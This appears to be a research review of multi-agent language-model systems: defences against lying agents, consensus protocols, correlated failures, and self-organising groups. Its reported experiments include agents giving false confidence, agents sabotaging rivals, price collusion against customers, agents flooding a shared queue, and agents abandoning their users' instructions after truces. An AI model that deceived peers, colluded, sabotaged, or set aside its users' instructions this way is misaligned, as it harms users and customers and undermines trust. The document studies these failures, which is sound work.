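Lee and colleagues tested false statements of confidence, using Byzantine agents that gave a weaker model's answers and claimed a confidence of 1.0. They compared Zheng and colleagues' method, which relies on stated confidence, with their own, in which each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself and discards some of the worst. Each group had seven agents, four of which ran a stronger model. The table shows the accuracy of those four before and after six rounds in a fully connected network.

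| Test | Stronger model | Byzantine agents | Stated confidence | Agents' own scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (100 problems) | GPT-4o mini | 1 | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Common sense (30 questions) | GPT-5 | 1 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | Qwen3-4B | 1 | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
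| Competition mathematics (HMMT-25) | GPT-5.6-sol | 3 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

A single lying agent could therefore ruin the confidence-weighted group's results, and using a strong model did not prevent this. In the last row, the group of seven had more Byzantine agents than the classical bound allows, but the agents that scored answers themselves still did well, again because they could check the mathematics without relying on other agents' reports.

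The comparison favours Lee and colleagues' method, because a false confidence score cannot affect agents that never look at it. A fairer attack would use a wrong answer written to persuade the agents doing the scoring, but the researchers did not try this. In four of the five tests, the stronger agents also ended slightly less accurate than they began, so they would have done better without any discussion. The weaker agents usually became more accurate, improving from 42% to 55% on MATH-500, for example. With seven agents and six rounds, the method requires 91 calls to a language model for each question, compared with seven if each agent answers once.

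### Credit for past answers

Trust can also depend on an agent's record, as it did in Strobel and colleagues' robot swarm. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, start every agent with the same credibility, such as 0.5, and update it after each question:

new credibility = old credibility × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

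The reward runs from −1 for a bad group answer to 1 for a good one. The contribution measures how much the agent influenced that answer, and η is the learning rate. With η = 0.2 and a contribution of 0.5, a score of 0.5 rises to 0.55 after a reward of 1 and falls to 0.45 after a reward of −1. A coordinating language model uses these scores when it combines the agents' next answers.

The main tests used five agents running on small models, with three of the agents instructed to introduce subtle errors. Credibility scoring usually raised accuracy by 5 to 20 percentage points compared with using a coordinator that did not see the scores, but in one case it lowered accuracy by 7 points. On arithmetic problems, a plain majority vote did better than credibility scoring, even though most of the agents were adversaries. One reason may be that the adversaries were easy to persuade, and some switched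 to the correct answer during the discussion.

The system can cope with a hostile majority because it relies on a judge outside the group. GPT-4o mini, a stronger model than any of the agents, rated the final answers and usually also estimated each agent's contribution. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced it with the small Llama 3.2 model, the best arithmetic result fell by 54%. On 50 programming problems, which even GPT-4o mini judged poorly, the team was right at most 16% of the time, compared with 32% for a single agent before any discussion. The researchers acknowledge that a judge good enough to mark the answers might do better by answering the questions itself. An attacker could also answer honestly until its credibility was high and then begin to lie.

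### What to leave to ordinary code

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, leave the reasoning to the models and use a protocol called Aegean to decide when they have agreed. The protocol accepts an answer only when enough agents support it for a set number of rounds, because agents may change their answers after reading each other's reasoning. In one example from the paper, three agents first answer 17, 17 and 13, then change to 13, 17 and 13, so a first-round vote would have chosen 17, the wrong answer. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B changed 70 of its 90 answers after seeing those of its peers, while DeepSeek-R1 changed 10.

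Aegean also stops waiting once enough agents agree. On the same kind of problem, the slowest of three models averaged 371 seconds per round and the fastest took 6. Across the tests, the protocol cut average delay by a factor of 1.2 to 20 and kept accuracy within 2.5% of other systems'. It tolerates agents that stop responding but not agents that lie.

Some guarantees of Ruan and colleagues' protocol depend only on its counting and stopping rule, which are code and can be analyzed like any other protocol. The guarantee that later answers are never worse than earlier ones also requires an assumption about the models, that an agent shown a better answer will match it. Ruan and colleagues support this assumption with experiments, not a proof. In Lee and colleagues' results, strong agents gave up correct answers for wrong ones when another agent lied, which shows how the assumption can fail.

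The online shop should also use code to count, enforce deadlines and discard extreme values, because small models often failed in the number game when they ran the procedure themselves. But if the agents have to agree on something that no test can settle, such as whether an apology to the customers is good enough, the protocol can ensure only that they all send the same apology.

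## How often language models fail together, and what voting recovers

A majority vote is useful only if the voters make different mistakes, even when ordinary code counts the votes perfectly. Software engineers studied this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system runs every version on each input and uses the majority output. Engineers who expected large gains assumed that the versions would fail independently.

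### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a large experiment that tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

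Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would be expected to fail on the same input about 126 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

Some of the same faults appeared in programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. One program with this fault failed on 231 inputs, and another failed on 37 of those same inputs and no others.

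Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to introduce N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the student programmers had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow diverse solutions. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were available. They also pointed to a NASA experiment with 20 programs, in which a team that included one of the critics had rejected the assumption that programs fail independently, too.

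Voting still helped. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority vote of three programs failed on about 40 on average. But if the programs had failed independently, a majority of three would have failed on only about one input in a million.

### Why separate work does not make failures separate

Programmers can work separately and still fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies a 1985 model of this effect to AI systems that write and check code. If b is the probability that the builder introduces a flaw in a given task, and t is the probability that the tester misses it, then the probability that a flaw gets past both is

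P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

E[b] and E[t] are averages over all tasks. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when tasks that are hard for the builder also tend to be hard for the tester.

Suppose half of the online shop's fixes are easy and half are hard. The fixer introduces a flaw in 1% of the easy ones and 19% of the hard ones, and the reviewer misses flaws at the same rates. Both rates average 10%, so multiplying the averages suggests that 1% of fixes will go live with a flaw. The true figure is 1.81%, because nearly all the flaws that go live are in the hard fixes, where both agents fail more often. Two agents that run on the same model may do worse still, since the model may miss in review the same flaws it introduces when writing code.

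### Programs written by language models

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, using the original specification. Of 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

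One bad program distorts that ratio of about four, making it look better than the students' ratio of ten. The program failed more than 10,000 times, so its failures would often have coincided with other programs' failures by chance, which raises the expected number of shared failures. The 13 programs written in Pascal had 419 shared failures, when independent failures would have produced about three.

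Ron and colleagues also tested majority voting in every possible group of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for trios, a much smaller improvement than the students' programs had shown. While 56% of single programs never failed, 68% of trios never did. The other trios failed on 416 inputs on average and never on more than 419, which suggests that nearly all of them failed on the same few hundred inputs. Voting protected well against the one very bad program, but poorly against a common mistake in geometry, which was the main cause of these shared failures. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through three points, although the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

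*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages, and the researchers discarded programs that failed a few basic tests. The remaining programs had an average reliability (the chance of passing every test for a problem) of 0.88. Majority voting among three programs raised reliability to 0.90, and voting among five raised it to 0.91.

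Nogueira and colleagues divided that gain by the gain that independent failures would have produced. Majority votes among five programs achieved 44% of this possible gain, so independent failures would have brought reliability to roughly 0.95. When all five programs came from the same model, they achieved only 24%.

Programs that fail on different inputs can still share a fault. The researchers examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs showed 16 patterns of failure, but most had the same underlying flaw of relying on overall measurements of a grid and ignoring how its values were arranged.

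### The same wrong answer

Multiple-choice questions allow a stricter test of whether two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models and had four options per question, pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, which covered 349 models and usually had ten options, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

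Models from the same developer agreed more often, by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Accuracy mattered more on the first, where two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones, after allowing for a shared developer. Some of this may come from the questions, because accurate models are wrong mainly on those with a very tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key, where they would naturally agree.

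Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in code, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. They suggest that strong models avoid simple errors that weaker ones share. Both findings could be true, since better models may fail together less often and still give the same wrong answer when they do.

Shared mistakes also distort the grades one model gives another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models scored too high, especially those from the same developer, because errors they shared with the key counted as correct. A reviewer in the shop could overrate the fixer's work for the same reason.

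### Forecasters and markets

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three models from different developers, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. Each model gave a probability of "yes", and its error was that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The pairwise correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. The three models were therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, by the formula for the effective number of agents. Some models had probably seen some of the outcomes in training, but removing the questions most suspected of this left the average correlation almost unchanged.

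Spiro compares these figures with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. The comparison is unreliable because an unexpected outcome gives all forecasters an error in the same direction. Three forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no training. The human figures also come from other studies, so part of the difference may be due to different questions.

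In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, trade in a simulated market on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy answering alone, which scored 70.2%. With 5 to 40 copies, accuracy stayed between 66% and 70%, and the equivalent number of independent forecasters stayed between 1.4 and 1.5.

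The questions came from a test of popular misconceptions, which may have raised the correlation. Begin and colleagues also found a cause in a common stage of training, in which developers teach a model to favour the kinds of answers that people or other models prefer. They compared versions of the Tulu 3 model from before and after this stage. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller size and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger, whose accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%. This training can therefore make additional copies less useful even when it makes each agent more accurate.

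### A million steps without an error

Voting among copies worked far better in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets one move in a thousand wrong would usually make its first mistake within the first few thousand moves.

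Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh agent, which received the strategy, the current position and the previous move. It returned the next move and the position that would result. For every move, the system collected answers until one had k more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability p, and all its errors are the same wrong answer, the correct answer wins with probability

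P(move correct) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

To see why, take k = 3 and suppose the correct answer wins by four votes to one. Any particular order of those votes has probability p⁴(1 − p). Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by four to one, with probability (1 − p)⁴p. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))³ times as likely as the second, and the same ratio holds between every sequence in which the correct answer wins and its swapped version. The odds in favour of the correct answer are therefore (p/(1 − p))³, or (p/(1 − p))ᵏ in general.

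If every move has the same p and votes are independent, the chance of completing all s moves without a mistake is

P(all correct) = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

With p = 0.999, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so at this error rate a task a thousand times longer needs a lead only one vote larger. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and the system got every move right.

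The task suited the method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the agents only had to carry it out. Each step was tiny and had one right answer, so ordinary code could compare votes exactly. If an agent had to produce several moves at once, two votes would count as the same only if the whole sequences matched, and the cost of running the agents would grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code can also solve the whole puzzle, which they chose to test whether models can carry out a long task.

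The errors were also close to random. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong both times. In the full run, the system threw away answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since these were more likely to be wrong. This also reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, though one move still took 18 rounds to settle.

The formula also explains why voting failed in Begin and colleagues' market. If a model is right only 40% of the time on some step and otherwise always makes the same mistake, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its chance of success to 23%. Voting among copies removes mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, but reinforces those that the model makes most of the time. The market's questions were built around misconceptions, so many of them led to mistakes of this second kind. On the puzzle, a single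 move that the model usually got wrong in the same way would probably have ruined the result.

### Compared with what?

To say that models fail together too often, a researcher has to decide how often independent models would do so. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show that this choice can determine the answer. They reanalysed the two leaderboards used by Kim and colleagues with a baseline that lets some questions be harder than others:

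P(model j is right on question i) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier questions, and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ is a standard function that turns the result into a probability. With this baseline, most of the excess agreement shrank, and some of it became slightly negative. Much of the apparent similarity between models could come from question difficulty.

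But the difficulty estimates came from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI models, the correlation among those models almost vanished, because a weakness they all shared made a question look hard. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added models from other developers. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement. The leaderboard models may therefore be less alike than earlier work suggested, or so alike that the method cannot detect their similarity.

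Why models fail together hardly matters for a vote. A bug gets past the majority whether the reviewers all miss it because it is too hard or because they were trained similarly. Knight and Leveson made the same point about their programs, saying that in operation it only matters whether they fail on the same input. The reason does matter for choosing a remedy, because a different model may not share the first model's tendencies but still miss the same bug because it is hard.

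### Predicting which models fail together

A designer who wants a second model could look for one whose writing differs from the first. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested this idea on 38 models. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured the difference between two texts, x and y, with a file-compression program:

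NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

C is the size of a text after compression, and xy is the two texts joined. If y repeats patterns from x, the program can reuse them, so adding y to x increases the compressed size only a little and the distance is small. The researchers also compared texts with their characters scrambled, to correct for similarities that came only from shared characters.

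Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers on ten benchmarks. After controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between difference in writing and shared wrong answers averaged −0.22 and was negative on all ten. Differences in meaning alone barely predicted shared wrong answers. The baseline already accounted for wrong answers that many models tend to choose, which addresses part of Jo and colleagues' objection.

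The effect is modest. Excess agreement among the most distant pairs was about half that among the closest, but still above zero. The measure requires no answer key, so it could help a designer draw up a shortlist, but even a large distance does not show that two models fail independently.

### What different models add

Mixing models usually helps, but the models in the group are still far from independent. The first three rows below give the share of the possible gain that majority votes among five programs achieved. The last two give the effective number of forecasters in a group of ten.

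| Study | What varied | Without variety | With variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nogueira and colleagues | Model | 24% | 44% |
| Nogueira and colleagues | Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Nogueira and colleagues | Style of prompt | 42% | 44% |
| Begin and colleagues | Model | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Begin and colleagues | Role, such as sceptic or domain expert | 1.6 | 2.1 |

New prompts seem to lower the correlation only slightly in Nogueira and colleagues' results and more in Begin and colleagues', but the comparisons differ. Nogueira and colleagues' groups with a single style of prompt could still contain several models, so they already had some variety. Begin and colleagues gave different roles to copies of one model. Assigning roles is therefore worth trying when a designer has only one model, and it did not reduce accuracy in Begin and colleagues' test. Making the copies' answers more random also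 lowered the correlation, but the most random setting cut accuracy from about 70% to 62%.

A mixed group may also have to include weaker models. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, the most reliable combination of two models reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS, the stronger of the two, reached 0.98 alone, and no combination beat it. The study left out the largest models of its time, so the best mix today may be different, but a designer should still compare any group with its strongest member.

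A check of a different kind can add more independence than another model. Ghanem recommends rule-based code-analysis tools and mathematical proofs for the faults they cover. To measure whether a builder and a tester fail together, Ghanem proposes dividing the tester's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. If the shop's reviewer misses 30% of the fixer's bugs but only 10% of bugs that someone else planted, the ratio is three. Replacing the reviewer with a different model is worthwhile if it lowers that ratio without increasing the share of bugs missed overall.

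## Experiments with self-organising groups of language-model agents

Agents in a self-organising group decide among themselves who does what, whereas researchers made that decision in most of the experiments so far. Two large projects from 2026 tested self-organising groups, and their results seem to conflict. In one, groups that chose their own roles did better than groups under a coordinator, and groups that lost members recovered almost at once. In the other, agents duplicated each other's work, flooded a shared system with requests and sabotaged other agents that had different instructions.

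### What each agent sees before it acts

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) tested over 20,000 configurations, with eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. The agents wrote answers to invented business tasks, such as reviewing the security of a software interface. The four main protocols differed in what an agent could see before it acted.

| Protocol | What an agent sees | Who chooses the roles | Pilot score | Larger test |
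|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The role that a lead agent has assigned to it | The lead agent | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | The finished work of every agent before it, in a fixed order | Each agent | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | What the other agents say they intend to do | Each agent | 0.510 | Not reported |
| Shared | The roles that agents took in earlier tasks | Each agent | 0.503 | Not reported |

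The pilot used eight agents on GPT-4.1 mini, and the larger test used 16 agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A separate language model rated each answer from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness. The score is the sum of these four ratings divided by 16, so the lowest possible score is 0.25.

In the pilot, the Sequential protocol scored 44% higher than full autonomy (Shared), with an average mark of 2.9 against 2.0. In the larger test, it scored 14% higher than the coordinator, with an average of 3.5 against 3.1. Two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, also scored about 12% higher with the Sequential protocol than with a coordinator.

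Suppose the online shop's five agents choose roles under each protocol. If they see only a record of past tasks, two may decide to test the fix because neither can see what the other is doing now. If they announce their plans first, both may notice the clash and switch to something else. A lead agent avoids the clash but has to divide the job before any agent has looked at the code. An agent that reads its predecessors' finished work can see what is still missing, and can sit out if nothing is.

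### How much comes from choosing roles

The comparison with the coordinator doesn't isolate the effect of letting agents choose their own roles, because agents in the Sequential protocol also read each other's finished work, while the coordinator's agents work in parallel. A lead agent that assigned roles and then had the others work in turn might have done just as well.

Dochkina tested the choice of roles more directly with eight agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 when its agents chose their roles and 0.574 when the roles were fixed, while GLM-5 scored 0.519 with chosen roles and 0.574 with fixed ones. Dochkina concludes that fixed roles work better below a capability threshold, because agents that choose their roles have to judge their own competence, reason over several steps and follow the protocol precisely. Claude's agents sat out 8.6% of the time and GLM-5's only 0.8%.

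Small differences in results from two models are weak evidence for a threshold. GLM-5 also gained 12% from the Sequential protocol, although its agents chose their own roles there too. Most of the protocol's advantage therefore probably comes from agents seeing finished work.

An experiment with coding agents supports this reading. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two agents separate requests that affected the same software, and counted the result as a success only if the final code satisfied both. Some pairs of requests were complementary, so the agents' code had to use the same interface. Others called for conflicting changes to the same code, although a careful programmer could satisfy both requests. The table shows success rates with Claude Opus 4.8.

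| Arrangement | Complementary requests | Conflicting requests |
|---|---|---|
| One agent has both requests | 86% | 62% |
| Two agents in parallel, unaware of each other | 57% | 16% |
| Two agents in parallel, with messages | 63% | 20% |
| Second agent starts from the first one's finished code | 77% | 54% |

Taking turns used about as many tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes) as working in parallel unaware of each other. Six other combinations of model and software showed the same pattern. When requests conflicted, the second agent still overwrote much of the first one's work in 23% of handovers. Taking turns is also slower, because each agent has to wait for those before it.

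A manager's authority may add little on written tasks. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) compared two teams that wrote reports on 43 gaming laptops. The teams had the same five roles, models and data, but one team's manager could order up to two revisions, while the other's could only comment. Reports from the team whose manager could only comment scored slightly higher for usefulness (4.72 against 4.62 out of 5) and for clarity. The team whose manager could order revisions used 51.5% more tokens. Its first drafts were just as good, but its final reports contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could". Its manager had no answer key for the business advice, so it could demand changes without knowing whether they were improvements. Both teams had fixed roles, so the experiment does not test self-chosen ones.

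### Losing agents and adding them

Dochkina also tested groups of 32 agents for resilience by removing random agents, removing hub agents, or switching a quarter of the agents to a different model. In each case, quality recovered within one iteration.

These tests used three more structured ways of coordinating instead of the Sequential protocol. The one that assigned subtasks according to each agent's developing skills had the highest resilience index (0.959), and the one with fixed roles had the lowest (0.844). This is some evidence for flexible roles, but not for letting agents choose them freely. In the pilot, the Sequential protocol had the highest resilience score of the four protocols, 0.829 compared with 0.774 for the coordinator, but the paper does not explain which shocks that score reflects.

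The shocks were also mild. Every agent was linked to every other, so a "hub" had no more links than any other agent, and removing one could not split the network. The missing agents sent no false information. Because each step brought a new task, a lost agent probably left little work unfinished.

Quality did not fall when agents were added. It was 0.964 with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256. But these were the simplest tasks, with a single subject and three to five steps, and the score with 64 agents left almost no room for improvement. About 45% of the 256 agents did not take part. This shows that surplus agents can stay out of a task without lowering quality, but not that 256 agents can share a difficult task. On the hardest tasks, which involved conflicting interests and missing information, groups of 32 and 64 scored only 0.614.

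All of these scores depend on a language model's judgement of a text. Dochkina acknowledges that such a judge may prefer longer answers, which could favour a protocol in which each agent adds to what came before. Some scores are also hard to explain. Under the structured methods, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.689 and the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.971. Dochkina suggests that fixed structures limit strong models, but the result could also come from the set-up or the marking. The study has a single author, so an independent repeat with tasks that a program can check would be more useful than further runs of the same kind.

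### Forty-five agents looking for flaws

In one experiment reported in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's own models, searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The agents all had the same instructions and shared a forum, where they could divide the work and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents, each assigned to its own part of the code.

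The self-organising group found 266 flaws and wrote about 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 and wrote 6.5 million. The group found 9.9 flaws per million tokens, compared with 3.2 for the independent agents. But roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core directories, the only places the independent agents were told to look. If only flaws in those directories are counted, the group's rate is about 5 per million tokens, which Anthropic regards as comparable to the independent agents' rate.

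Much of the group's apparent advantage therefore came from its freedom to search elsewhere, and independent agents with the same freedom might also have found many of those flaws. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so using both methods would find more than either alone. With a second model, Opus 4.8, the group found 41 flaws and the independent agents found 14, with three in common, according to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's summary of the study.

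Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that independent agents can find a flaw contained in one piece of code by each scanning a different part. Coordination should matter more when a flaw only becomes visible by combining findings from several places. The search also tolerated faults, because an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil the other agents' work.

### Work that has to fit together

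The same kind of group did much worse at building a computer game. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours on a text-based fantasy game, using a forum and a shared code repository. Some groups were told to form their own teams, some were given a list of teams to form, and some had a chief executive agent that assigned the work. These differences hardly mattered, but all the games were so bad that a real advantage for one structure might not have shown.

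The models differed in how they handled each other's code. When an agent finishes a change, it opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the main version. In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and agents running Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they merged few of them. The requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. For both models, the share of requests merged fell steeply as the groups grew.

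Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both merged most of its changes and worked on files that other agents had also written. A high merge rate can therefore mean that agents coordinate well or that they barely work together. Keeping to separate files is often sensible, but it doesn't help when the pieces have to fit together, as the game's map, combat and inventory do.

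The difficulty appears even with two agents. *CooperBench* (2026) gave pairs of agents more than 600 tasks in which each agent added a different feature to the same software. The pairs succeeded about 30% less often than a single agent that added both features. Mediratta and colleagues examined the failures of parallel agents with conflicting requests. In 58% of these failures, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no way of combining the agents' code passed both sets of tests. Neither agent was faulty by itself in these cases, so a spare agent of either kind would not have helped.

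### The same choice at the same moment

Agents running on the same model often make the same choice when they face the same situation. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at once, and 18 of them named their branch, a separate line of work in the repository, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, and those working on similar projects ran into similar problems. The agents could have messaged each other to choose different projects, but did not.

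Dochkina's agents seem to show the opposite. In ten tasks under the Sequential protocol, 16 agents used 115 different role names, though different names do not guarantee different work. Those agents could see earlier choices, whereas the 30 agents in the game experiment chose at the same time. When Dochkina's agents chose simultaneously, under the Shared protocol, they duplicated roles too.

Agents that make identical choices can overwhelm a shared resource, which is a more serious problem than duplicate branch names. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. Each agent had a reason to send requests more often when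 the queue was busy, which made the queue busier, and spare agents would have added to the load.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, studied this problem on a very small scale. In each round, three or four agents decided independently whether to request a unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. They knew the capacity and saw how many had made requests in recent rounds. If three agents share one unit and each requests it at random with probability 1/3, at least two do so with probability

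3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) + (1/3)³ = 7/27

which is about 26%. With four agents and two units, the corresponding figure is 31%. The language-model agents overloaded the resource far more often, in 54% of rounds with smaller models and 72.5% with larger ones. Agents that reason alike about the same history tend to reach the same conclusion, so a quiet round can send all of them back at once. The comparison between model sizes is unreliable because other settings also varied, and some agents had instructions to be optimistic or contrarian.

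Ordinary code can prevent this kind of failure, for example by limiting each agent's requests or making it wait a random length of time. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules, but warns that its success depends on the agents' instructions and their willingness to cooperate.

Agents can also coordinate successfully at the expense of customers. In a pricing game, three to eight sellers with identical costs were each told to maximise their own profit. Sellers with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and those without one still matched each other's prices through a public list.

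### Spotting a liar and hearing a lone witness

A group without a leader also depends on its members knowing whom to believe. Anthropic tested this with an agent that had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent had no warning. Because the reports overlapped, a lie would eventually contradict what honest scouts said. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better. The test had only one liar, and a reader of the study suggested trying 30 to 50 sources, some of which tell the same false story.

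In another of Anthropic's tests, agents had to believe a colleague who knew something the others did not. Groups of four chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four members favoured the wrong option, while facts held by individual members pointed to the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs. Groups on the other models chose correctly in 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

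Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example of such a task. Four agents must choose one of three shelters. All of them know that West City and East Town are ready to receive people, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. But one agent knows that the river level is just below the bridge to West City, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts make North Hill, which also has a road, the right choice. Each fact alone changes little, so an agent may not bother to mention it.

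Across 15 models, groups got 30.1% of such tasks right, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The agents could reason well enough once they had shared the facts. When GPT-4.1 agents had to disclose all their facts in their first message, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 4% to 93%.

Agents that discount any claim without support from others would ignore the scout's lie, but also the honest agent's warning about the dam. The two look similar to a listener because each is something that nobody else reports. If agents accept every such claim, they hear the warning but also believe the lie. They would do better to distinguish reports that contradict what others have observed from reports that only add to it. The dam warning contradicts the group's conclusion but none of the facts the group has reported.

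Results from Li and colleagues also suggest that the best amount of disagreement varies between groups. Instructing one of four agents to dissent raised accuracy from 23% to 49% for GPT-4.1, but lowered it from 89% to 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models did better with a fixed procedure in which each agent shared one or two important facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summarised the evidence before voting. On the 18 tasks, this procedure raised accuracy from 4% to 80% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

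### When the agents want different things

In all the tests of pooling facts, the agents had the same goal. Anthropic also gave incompatible instructions to three agents running on the same model. Each had to convert the same program to a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times per model, with each run lasting up to four hours.

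All the models tested soon began to sabotage their rivals, but 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent winning by force or never settled. In other runs, all but one of the agents gave up. Greater capability did not reliably make agents more peaceful, since in some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force before the agents reached a truce.

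The agents returned to their tasks after every setback, which is resilience by most definitions, but their persistence kept the conflict going. Some truces also left users without what they had asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest between the languages, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions.

Everyday requests can cause milder versions of the same problem. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated users who shared things such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. A team leader and clear priorities helped agents share a budget. Blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with food orders.

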